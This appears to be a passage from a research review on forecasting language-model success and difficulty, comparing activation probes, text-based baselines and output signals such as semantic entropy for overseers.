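| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

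On TriviaQA itself, the activations had no advantage over the text. The embedding predictor in the table beat the direction for five of the six models, and a more flexible one based on decision trees beat it for all six. The direction did better on new kinds of question, where it was the best of the three methods for every model on birth years and cities, and for five of the six on medals. Stated confidence usually predicted success poorly, but on simple sums Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence (0.91) did better than its activations (0.84).

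Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text predictor learned quirks of trivia questions, while the direction captures something general about the model's competence. But the two predictors differ in fitting method as well as input, and the difference of means used to find the direction may transfer better than the logistic regression used on the embeddings. The direction could also reflect how familiar a name is, which would transfer well between sets of factual questions. Among the correct answers for one model, the highest scores went to the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which most models are likely to know.

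The trivia direction scored close to chance on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent correctness in recalling facts and correctness in mathematical reasoning separately. The division can't simply be between facts and arithmetic, though, because the direction worked well on simple sums. The models also had to answer the GSM8K word problems immediately, without the written working a model would normally do, and they got only 11% to 44% right. A direction fitted to GSM8K itself classified questions with 65% to 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for the trivia direction, so there is some signal for these problems along a different direction.

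Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. The questions that got this reply scored very low on the direction, partly because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong when they fitted it. But these questions also scored lower than those the models attempted and got wrong, which supports the researchers' suggestion that the direction reflects something like confidence.

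### Human difficulty and success rate on the same problems

Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted probes for both difficulty for humans and each model's own success rate on the same AMC problems, which avoids the confound in Lugoloobi and Russell's comparison of AMC with GSM8K. Their models included GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI whose reasoning effort can be set to low, medium or high.

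They also fitted two baselines that used only the text of the question. One used its word count. The other used TF-IDF, which represents a text by the words it contains, giving more weight to words that are rare in other texts. The table gives Spearman correlations with each target.

| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
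|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty: length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Success rate: linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success rate: TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Success rate: length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

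Human difficulty is clearly easier to predict than a model's success rate, but much of it can be predicted from vocabulary alone. The probe improves on TF-IDF, a word-based baseline, by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for success rate. Activations therefore add slightly more beyond vocabulary when predicting success rate, even though those probes are less accurate. Sampling noise also lowers the accuracy of the success-rate probes, especially for GPT-OSS-20B.

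The best evidence that the two signals differ comes from a direct comparison by Lugoloobi and colleagues. They predicted whether the most common of GPT-OSS-20B's five answers would be right, using either a probe fitted to the model's own results or the actual human difficulty scores. The probe was more accurate at all three levels of reasoning effort, which would not have been possible if it had detected only human difficulty. As effort increased, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the human scores fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

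A probe that predicts a model's success doesn't show that the model holds private information about its own abilities. The probe could learn from the model's results that the model is weak at geometry, for example, and then only need to recognise geometry problems. Any other predictor trained on the same results could learn that too.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) also describes a probe that predicts, from the last token of the prompt, whether a model's first program will pass its tests. The probe averaged an AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. But length is an easy baseline to beat, and other text-based predictors can come closer to a probe. On a different set of programming problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' best TF-IDF predictor reached 0.86, close to the 0.91 of their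 best probe.

How well probes transferred from one set of mathematics problems to another depended on the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted probes to GSM8K and tested them on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 comes. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the GSM8K probe had an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.85 of a probe fitted to MATH itself. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long reasoning before it answers, the GSM8K probe had an AUROC of 0.59 and the MATH probe 0.74.

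### The decline with a larger reasoning budget

As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort increases, its accuracy on the AMC problems rises from 60% to 84%, but the success-rate correlations fall from 0.58 to 0.40. When Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether the most common of five answers would be right, the average AUROC over three sets also fell, from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. They conclude that the signal becomes harder to read as the model reasons more.

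The results for each set are less uniform than the average suggests:

| Problem set | Test problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

The probe's performance did not decline on MATH, although the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. AIME 2025 accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in the probe's average performance, and at high effort it had only two failures for the probe to rank.

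Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network that can combine activations in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. At high effort its average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe, and they infer that the signal is still present in a form that linear probes can't detect. Two results undermine this inference. The nonlinear probe's whole advantage came from AIME, where it scored 0.86, and it did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K. When the target was the success rate on AMC problems, it also did far worse at high effort, with a correlation of 0.11 against the linear probe's 0.40.

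The AMC results are better evidence of a real decline, because they cover almost 3,000 problems. But some of that decline has nothing to do with the model's activations. The TF-IDF predictor's AUROC also fell, from 0.69 to 0.63, and its correlation with the success rate fell from 0.42 to 0.25. The words in the problems hadn't changed, so the outcomes must have become harder to predict.

There are two likely reasons. First, once a model solves most problems, many of its measured success rates are tied at five out of five, which leaves less of a ranking to predict. Second, when a model reasons at length, more of what decides the outcome happens after the point where the probe reads the activations. If a failure comes from a mistake halfway through a long argument, activations from before the argument began can show at most that such a mistake is likely.

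### Reasoning length and human difficulty

Lugoloobi and colleagues propose a reason why the two kinds of difficulty differ. They compared the length of GPT-OSS-20B's output on AMC problems with human difficulty, the model's actual success and the success their probes predicted. The model wrote more on problems that people find hard, especially at higher effort. They argue that length follows human difficulty more than the model's risk of failure, because the model writes at length on problems that are hard for people even when it can solve them reliably.

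If so, an overseer shouldn't treat long reasoning as a sign that the model is likely to fail. But their results don't settle this, because longer outputs also went with lower success, and that relationship too grew stronger with effort, as one would expect if length followed the risk of failure. They plot both relationships but don't give coefficients that would show which is stronger. A better test would take problems that the model solves equally often and check whether it still writes more on those that people find harder.

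### Whether a model's own activations have an advantage

If a model's activations contain information about its own chance of success, they should predict its results better than another model's activations do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave all three models the same questions and fitted probes to predict each model's success from either its own activations or another model's.

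On the full test sets, probes predicted a model's success about as well from another model's activations as from its own, for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. This is possibly because the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Their results agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe could therefore do well by picking up the other model's chance of success, which would hide any information specific to the model it was meant to predict.

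Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested their existing probes, fitted to the full question sets, on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and question set, by about 5%. This advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with the model trying to retrieve a fact from memory and either finding it or not. A model's own activations still had no advantage in mathematics. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, showed the same overall pattern.

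The test favours a model's own activations. On these questions, the other model succeeds exactly where the target fails, so information about the other model's own success leads to wrong predictions about the target. The 5% may therefore overstate how much an overseer would gain from using the model's own activations. It still indicates that activations contain some information specific to each model, since otherwise nothing in them would mislead the probe. The result also agrees with the small difference that Kadavath and colleagues found between their two models in 2022.

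The mathematics result is a problem for Lugoloobi and colleagues, whose evidence comes entirely from mathematics and programming. Their probes predict failures better than human difficulty does, but the information may be available to any capable model that reads the problem. Running the same comparison on GPT-OSS-20B at different levels of effort would test their claim more directly, but nobody has done this.

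The lack of private information could be convenient for an overseer. Companies often withhold their models' activations, but an overseer with a record of which questions a closed model got right could train a probe on an open model's activations to predict the closed model's success. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that this might work almost as well as probing the closed model itself, at least when the two models have similar ability.

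### Forecasting the activations of an answer

A model's activations before it answers contain information about more than its chance of success. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used simple probes on the prompt's activations to predict features of the response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps and the model's confidence in its answer.

He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, went further and predicted the activations of the answer itself. They mainly studied Qwen3.5-9B, which is newer than most models in the probing studies. They sampled four answers to each of 500,000 prompts from real conversations and averaged the activations over the words of each answer. They then trained predictors, which they call metamodels, to estimate the average for a prompt from the activations the model computes while reading it.

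A linear metamodel explained 78% of the variation between prompts, and the best nonlinear one explained 88%. The nonlinear metamodel explained 76% and 72% on two sets of prompts unlike its training data. The forecasts also helped predict unwanted behaviour, such as deception. He and Jiralerspong fitted classifiers to the activations of real answers and applied them to the forecast activations. In all four groups of behaviours they tested, this worked better with the nonlinear metamodel than predicting behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, though some gains were small. They did not test whether the forecasts predict correct answers.

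Much of the predictable variation in a model's answers was not specific to that model. A nonlinear metamodel explained 81% of the variation in Qwen3.5-9B's answers when it used activations from the older Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 86% when it used Qwen3.5-9B's own activations. For Gemma 4 12B, which comes from a different company, the figures were 82% and 85%. The small advantage of using a model's own activations could reflect knowledge that only the target model has, or the older Qwen2.5 may just represent the prompts less well.

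He and Jiralerspong also tried to forecast how much a model's answers to the same prompt would differ. This variation is related to difficulty because a model that succeeds about half the time must give different answers on different attempts. The predicted and actual amounts of variation had a rank correlation of up to 0.83 for Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary conversations, but only up to 0.37 for Gemma 4.

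## The view that probes read the problem and not the attempt

A probe on activations from before the answer can't distinguish between attempts at the same problem. Other researchers fit probes to activations from the reasoning itself and report that the probes predict whether the answer will be right, sometimes after only a few words. If the prediction reflects how the attempt is going, an overseer could stop a failing attempt early or call in a reviewer. Bulut objects that the prediction may reflect only how hard the problem is, which can be enough to produce a high pooled AUROC.

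The objection is right about scores pooled across problems, which most of these studies report. When researchers compare attempts at the same problem, probes usually do little better than chance early in an attempt. There is some signal, mostly later in an attempt or when a model rushes to a wrong answer.

### Splitting a pooled AUROC

Some of the success-failure pairs behind a pooled AUROC come from the same problem and the rest from different problems, so the score splits in two:

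pooled AUROC = w × within-problem AUROC + (1 − w) × between-problem AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs that come from the same problem.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the problem with a coding agent, a model that works in steps by running commands and reading the results. The agent attempted two tasks from the Django software project ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a 0.1 chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 0.9 chance. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs:

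- 81 pairs match a success on the easy task with a failure on the hard one, and the predictor orders them correctly.
- 1 pair matches a success on the hard task with a failure on the easy one, and the predictor gets it wrong.
- 18 pairs come from a single task, nine from each. They are ties, which count as half.

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90, and the within-problem AUROC is 0.50. With w = 0.18 and a between-problem AUROC of 81/82, or 0.988, the formula gives the same pooled value: 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

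Same-problem pairs become much rarer as the number of problems grows. For one model's ten attempts at each of 500 coding problems, w was about 0.0007. If a predictor improved from chance to perfect at separating successes from failures on the same problem, while its ranking of different problems stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004. Many probing studies collect only one attempt per problem, which makes w zero, so their pooled AUROC is based only on comparisons between different problems.

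Bulut checked whether a probe improves on a question-only baseline, which researchers can do even with one attempt per problem. Bulut also used many attempts per problem to compute the within-problem AUROC directly.

### The prediction after four tokens

Bulut mainly challenges a result from David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. David gave two 8-billion-parameter models 1,500 problems from MATH, half easy and half hard, and each model attempted each problem once. A linear probe on the final-layer activations of the latest four tokens had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. David concludes that reasoning models assess their own chance of success almost immediately.

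The probe did far better than predictors based on the model's uncertainty about its next token and the length of the text so far, which reached an AUROC of 0.59 at best. But David did not include a question-only baseline, and even a crude one would have scored well. Qwen3-8B, one of the models, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so the difficulty label alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77 for that model. When David tested the two groups separately, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. Those scores are well above chance, but problems within each group still vary in difficulty.

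Bulut rebuilt the experiment with public data that contained 256 attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut ran the recorded attempts through the model to get the activations, then fitted a probe of the same design. The probe's pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, almost the same as David's. Bulut then applied the probe to the 22 problems with a sufficient mix of right and wrong attempts, and compared only attempts at the same problem.

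| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The within-problem AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at every point Bulut tested. After four tokens, its 95% interval ran from 0.466 to 0.527, so an average effect large enough to matter in practice is unlikely.

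The pooled AUROC also dropped quickly. Bulut attributes this to information about the prompt, which the first few tokens still carry but which fades as the model writes. But David's AUROC stayed around 0.8 for about 100 tokens, so Bulut's reconstruction matches the original only at the start. The experiments used different models, and Bulut's probe had far fewer problems to learn from, which might account for the difference. Bulut's result is strong evidence against David's reading of the first four tokens, but it is less clear what David's probe detected after that.

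### How much difficulty alone can predict

Bulut also measured how high an AUROC a predictor can reach without any information about the attempt. Bulut took 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems and scored each answer by the share of the model's other answers to the same problem that were right. For the 92% of problems with only one other answer, the score was whether that answer was right. This crude predictor reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut found in published work on probes. On 64 graduate-level science questions that Llama-3.3-70B had attempted 256 times each, the same method reached 0.917.

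So difficulty could account for the published scores, though this doesn't prove that it does. The predictor also used the model's own results on each problem, an advantage no overseer would have on a new one. Baselines that use only the text are usually weaker.

Bulut also tested whether the first 512 tokens of an attempt add anything to a text-based baseline, and fixed the analysis before seeing the test results. The attempts came from two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The baseline used each problem's difficulty level and topic, five simple counts from its text, and which model was answering. Bulut then added fifteen measurements from the attempt, such as how uncertain the model was about its next token and how much its activations changed from one token to the next.

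The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.167. For a second outcome, whether new attempts with a budget of 4,096 tokens would usually succeed, the point estimate fell from 0.88 to 0.78. The main test covered only 33 attempts at 17 problems, and its interval includes both a small loss and a substantial gain. The fifteen measurements are also much cruder than a probe on the full activations. This test alone would not be a good reason to give up on early signals, and Bulut treats it as supporting evidence.

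### Early signs of failure on easy problems

The reconstructed probe was trained on many problems at once, so it might have missed a weaker signal about the attempt. After the main analysis, Bulut ran two checks for such a signal. One check subtracted the average activations over all attempts at a problem from those of each attempt, which removes what the attempts have in common. A new probe fitted to what remained, and tested on different problems, was at chance after four tokens. It reached 0.556 after 32 tokens and 0.52 to 0.54 later. A signal does seem to carry over from one problem to another, but it is very weak.

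Bulut also fitted a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. For three of them, the AUROC after four tokens was between 0.78 and 0.92. In two, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had skipped its usual reasoning and answered. In the third, successful and failed attempts were similar in length but differed in content from the start.

These three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, and the model solved each of them more than 80% of the time. Bulut found no early signal on the problems the model usually failed, which is a obstacle to predicting most failures. The three exceptions are still useful, because a filter based on difficulty would let them through, and a monitor of the attempt would need to catch their rare failures.

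In many attempts, a probe may have little to detect early on because the outcome is still open. Bulut stopped the two small models partway through their reasoning and sampled several continuations from each stopping point. Among 148 partial attempts whose first four continuations gave mixed results, 55 had between three and five successes in eight continuations. All eight start from identical activations, so no probe at that point could have predicted which of them would succeed.

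### Coding agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied the same test to agents, which may take dozens of turns on a task. They used public records of agents attempting the same tasks several times. The largest set contains 80,036 attempts at 3,591 coding tasks by three Llama-3 models. They trained a predictor on visible behaviour, such as message lengths, errors and repetition, and compared it with a predictor based only on how often the same model failed the same task.

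| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate on the task only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The failure rate has by far the highest pooled AUROC but cannot separate attempts at one task. Some of its advantage comes from reflecting which of the three models was acting. Like Bulut's predictor, it also depends on past results. A baseline that used only the task description and the name of the software project reached just 0.598, less than the behavioural predictor reached after two turns. An agent's early behaviour can therefore help show how hard a task is, even when it does little to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed.

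The within-problem AUROC rises as the attempt goes on. Attempts that finish early drop out of the later rows, which could distort the trend, so the researchers repeated the analysis on a fixed group of attempts that lasted at least ten turns. The AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

But the growth did not appear for every agent. In 67,074 attempts by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-problem AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 from the second turn to the twentieth. In a third set, with 17 models, the AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models (a correlation of −0.66), and was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than capability, so the cause is uncertain, but a monitor that works on a weak agent may not work on its successor.

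All these predictors used visible behaviour, and activations might contain more. To check, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used ten attempts at each of 500 tasks by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They replayed the recorded text through each model and fitted linear probes to several layers after one, three, five and ten turns. The within-problem AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The same method perfectly detected a planted feature that gave away the outcome, so the weak results don't come from a broken probe. The Laguna data rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a smaller effect such as 0.53.

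For Laguna, a baseline that used only the length of the text so far and the number of turns had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best activation probe's at all four points. The baseline's within-problem AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

The researchers also found a flaw in how some studies test monitors partway through an attempt. Checking a monitor after 25% of an attempt requires knowing the attempt's total length, which is unknown while it is running. Length is related to success, so this choice of checkpoint leaks information about the outcome. One published monitor, Automata, had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the attempt.

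### Sorting problems and recognising new kinds

None of this matters much to an overseer who only wants to decide which problems to send to a stronger model. That decision depends on differences between problems, which the probes detect, and Bulut accepts that routing is a sound use for them. Pre-generation probes, such as those of Lugoloobi and colleagues, are not meant to measure the attempt, and they still beat baselines based on the question's words. In a replay of recorded agent attempts, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that choosing tasks by difficulty helped more than stopping attempts early.

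One version of the objection does apply to sorting. A probe might learn that certain kinds of problem are hard, then have no basis for judging a new kind. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, using 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds. In one kind, the task is to identify which actions are possible in a given situation. In another, it is to find an action that can never become possible.

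They derived the difficulty labels from models' results with an extension of IRT in which success requires two separate abilities:

P(correct) = P(success on ability 1) × P(success on ability 2)

Each factor has the same form as the Rasch model, so every problem has two difficulty scores. Huang and colleagues interpret one ability as working out the immediate effects of actions, and the other as surveying everything that could eventually happen. A high level of one can't make up for a low level of the other, because the probabilities multiply.

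They then fitted linear probes to the activations of two Qwen3.5 models to predict both scores. They tested each probe on one kind of problem that was left out of its training data. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Predictor | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Activations with surface features removed | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Surface features only | 3.81 | 3.81 |
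| Kind of problem only | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Activations with shuffled labels | 3.99 | 4.24 |

Knowing the kind of problem doesn't help when that kind was absent from the training data, so an error of 4.00 is roughly what guessing would give. The probe on the larger model cut this error by about a third, so it had learned something that carries over to new kinds of problem. Much of what it learned may be simple surface features, though, such as the number of possible actions and the length of the plan. When Huang and colleagues removed the part of the activations that such features could predict, the probe lost more than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. They also chose the layer that worked best on the left-out problems, which makes the probes look more accurate than they are.

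The experiment supports using activations to sort unfamiliar problems, at least within planning. It doesn't test whether probes can read an attempt, because a problem's two difficulty scores don't vary between attempts.

### Signals before an answer is stated

Bulut discusses three studies that look for signs of success later in the reasoning, and they differ in whether they hold the problem fixed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probe the points where a model has just written an intermediate answer, and report AUROCs above 0.9. A single attempt can contain both right and wrong intermediate answers, so their data would allow a comparison within a problem, but they don't report one. Bulut predicts that the AUROCs would be substantially lower in such a comparison. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought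 Reasoning*, do compare attempts at the same problem, but only for probes that read the complete attempt. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, find that right and wrong attempts diverge late, which fits the results for agents.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) provides the best evidence of an early signal with the problem held fixed. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times. Kirin mainly studied Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times per token. Given a few facts and rules, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question. The probe used activations averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin left out any answer that had stated a conclusion by then.

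Across questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it had written. To test whether difficulty explained the probe's advantage, Kirin generated 1,164 harder questions and added facts about each one, such as the number of steps in the proof, to the confidence baseline. The baseline then reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain just included zero.

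Kirin then paired right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval: 64% to 83%), and the baseline did so in 52%. Difficulty can't explain this result, since both answers in a pair are to the same question.

The probe seems to detect when a model will answer too soon. In 185 of the 237 pairs from the harder questions, the wrong answer came earlier than the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the rest. This resembles the two problems in Bulut's data where failed attempts were unusually short. Signs that a model will answer too soon apparently appear within the first few dozen tokens.

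Those signs are also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs, so an overseer who can read the reasoning would gain little from the activations. The result may also not generalize. The probe was right for 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, and both figures are compatible with chance.

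Kirin and Bulut may disagree about early signals partly because 48 tokens is not equally early in both experiments. Kirin's model could write at most 448 tokens, so the first 48 were often a sizeable part of the answer. Kirin's probe also used several layers and every token up to that point, while Bulut's reconstruction used the last four tokens in one layer.

The loops let Kirin test when information about an answer's quality becomes readable. With the question again held fixed, a probe ranked *finished* candidate answers. At layer 8, it chose a best answer 40% of the time using activations from the first pass, 56% from the second and 63% from the third, where chance was 28%. A similar probe also worked on a model without loops, though less well. Many of the wrong candidates were deliberately corrupted versions of correct answers, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

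### Locating the step where reasoning fails

A harder test is whether a probe can find *where* an attempt went wrong. This compares steps within a single attempt, so the problem's difficulty and wording can't help the probe. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two Qwen3 reasoning models solving hard mathematics problems, in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*.

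They took attempts that ended in a wrong answer, cut each one off at various points, and let the model continue several times from each point. They defined the failing step as the point after which the success rate of these continuations never again exceeds 10%. If a model sets up a problem correctly, makes a sign error and then builds on it, the failing step is the one with the sign error. Some attempts have no such step, because the problem was too hard for the model from the beginning or because the model could still have recovered at the end.

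Failing steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through an attempt. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the attempt's length. On 2,289 attempts by the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the failing step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes did beat it in one of two training setups, so the activations probably contain a little information beyond length. The only type of probe they tested on the 8-billion-parameter model also did worse than the rule.

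The labels may be too noisy for a fair test, since they depend on 4 to 16 continuations at each point. The researchers also found that, for about half of the attempts, the activations they had stored for the final step came from an earlier one. The results might improve with better data.

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.81, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a predictor based on features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. These are pooled figures, and the researchers controlled for difficulty statistically instead of comparing attempts at the same problem. But they also compared steps within an attempt. In the larger model, the probe's estimate was lower at the failing step than at other steps in a similar position, which is some evidence of a signal about the attempt itself. They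 detected no such drop in the smaller model, where they had far fewer attempts to compare.

Even in the larger model, the drop was too small to reliably signal failure. At the end of the attempt, the probe still estimated at least a 50% chance of success for 81% of the attempts that had passed a failing step, compared with only 47% of the wrong attempts from which the model could still have recovered.

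## The view that a model's outward behaviour shows difficulty well enough

Probes need a model's activations, which companies usually withhold for their strongest models. According to the fourth view, an overseer can do without activations because a model's answers already show well enough how hard a problem is. On a hard problem, a model tends to write more and to give different answers when the question is repeated or reworded.

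These signals are moderately good at ranking problems by how many other models fail them. Models' own forecasts of success are less dependable because they are usually much too high and often rank tasks only a little better than chance. Few researchers have tested probes and outward behaviour on the same items, so it is mostly unknown which works better.

### Signals in a model's answers

The simplest method is to ask a question several times and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy is a more refined version, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

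semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. *HalluScan* (2026), which compares methods for detecting false statements by models, uses a second model to check whether two answers imply each other, and groups them if they do.

Suppose a model answers a probability question ten times. Six answers mean one half, three mean one third and one means two thirds:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

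The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if all ten differed. Grouping answers by meaning matters because the model might write one half as "1/2" three times, as "0.5" twice and in words once. Counting these as different answers would raise the entropy to 1.50, although the answers would differ no more in meaning.

Semantic entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right. In Wunderlich's car-wash test, 33 models wrongly chose to walk in all ten runs. Each would have a semantic entropy of 0 on that question, the same as on a trivially easy one.

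Rewording a problem can expose instability in a model's answers that repeating the same wording misses. Bao and colleagues had a model rewrite each problem in seven ways, such as reordering the premises, turning the text into a dialogue or translating it into Chinese. Their measure, perturbation inconsistency, is the share of the 21 pairs of answers that don't match.

Qwen3-8B correctly answered the original version of one HARP problem about a complex number. Across seven rewordings, it chose the right option twice, the same wrong option three times, and gave no readable answer twice. Only four of the 21 pairs of answers match, so the inconsistency is 17/21, or 0.81. Six of the eight reference models failed this problem. Unreadable answers always count as mismatches, so the measure partly reflects whether a model keeps to the expected format.

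Two other signals, solution length and mean token entropy, need only one answer from the model. Solution length is the number of tokens in the answer. Mean token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the whole answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) warns that token-level measures mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing. For example, a model may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities even when it would reach the same answer every time.

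An overseer can ask a model how confident it is without having it answer the problem. Bao and colleagues asked models for a probability of success from 0 to 100, a label from "very sure" to "very unsure", and a rating of the problem's difficulty from 1 to 5.

### Ranking problems by population difficulty

Bao and colleagues tested these signals on 500 problems from each of E2H-AMC and HARP. They compared each model's signals with the population difficulty computed from the other seven reference models, so a model's own failures could not inflate the result. The table gives average Spearman correlations, first for all problems and then for those the model answered correctly.

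| Signal | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, correct only | HARP, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.550 | 0.423 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.398 |
| Solution length | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.481 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.133 | 0.150 |

Across all problems, the first three signals reach about 0.5, roughly twice as high as token entropy. The first two signals are averaged over four models per set and the others over eight, so small differences between rows mean little. Length does about as well as the two signals that take more work to obtain, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems people find hard.

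Models' ratings of a problem's difficulty correlated 0.39 with population difficulty on E2H-AMC and 0.47 on HARP. Their stated probability of success correlated less strongly, at 0.29 and 0.39. A rating takes only one digit of output, so it can substitute for repeated sampling while using less compute.

On HARP, one model's instability predicts other models' failures about as well as four models' results predict those of another four, so a correlation of 0.5 is stronger than it seems. Bao and colleagues split the eight reference models into two groups of four in every possible way and compared the groups' difficulty rankings. The median correlation was 0.46 on HARP and 0.82 on E2H-AMC, where the signals fall well short of it.

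The first three signals stay fairly strong on problems the model answered correctly. Bao and colleagues conclude that these signals carry information about difficulty beyond whether the model is right. But they judged correctness from a single answer. For example, Qwen3-8B counts as correct on the complex-number problem, although it solved only two of the seven rewordings. Instability on "correct" problems may therefore still reflect the model's low success rate on them. A stricter test would compare problems that the model solves equally often over many samples.

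On problems the model got wrong, the correlations drop to between 0.14 and 0.21, so the signals are weak predictors of whether most other models would also fail. This is a weakness because an overseer would especially like to find failures on problems that other models can solve.

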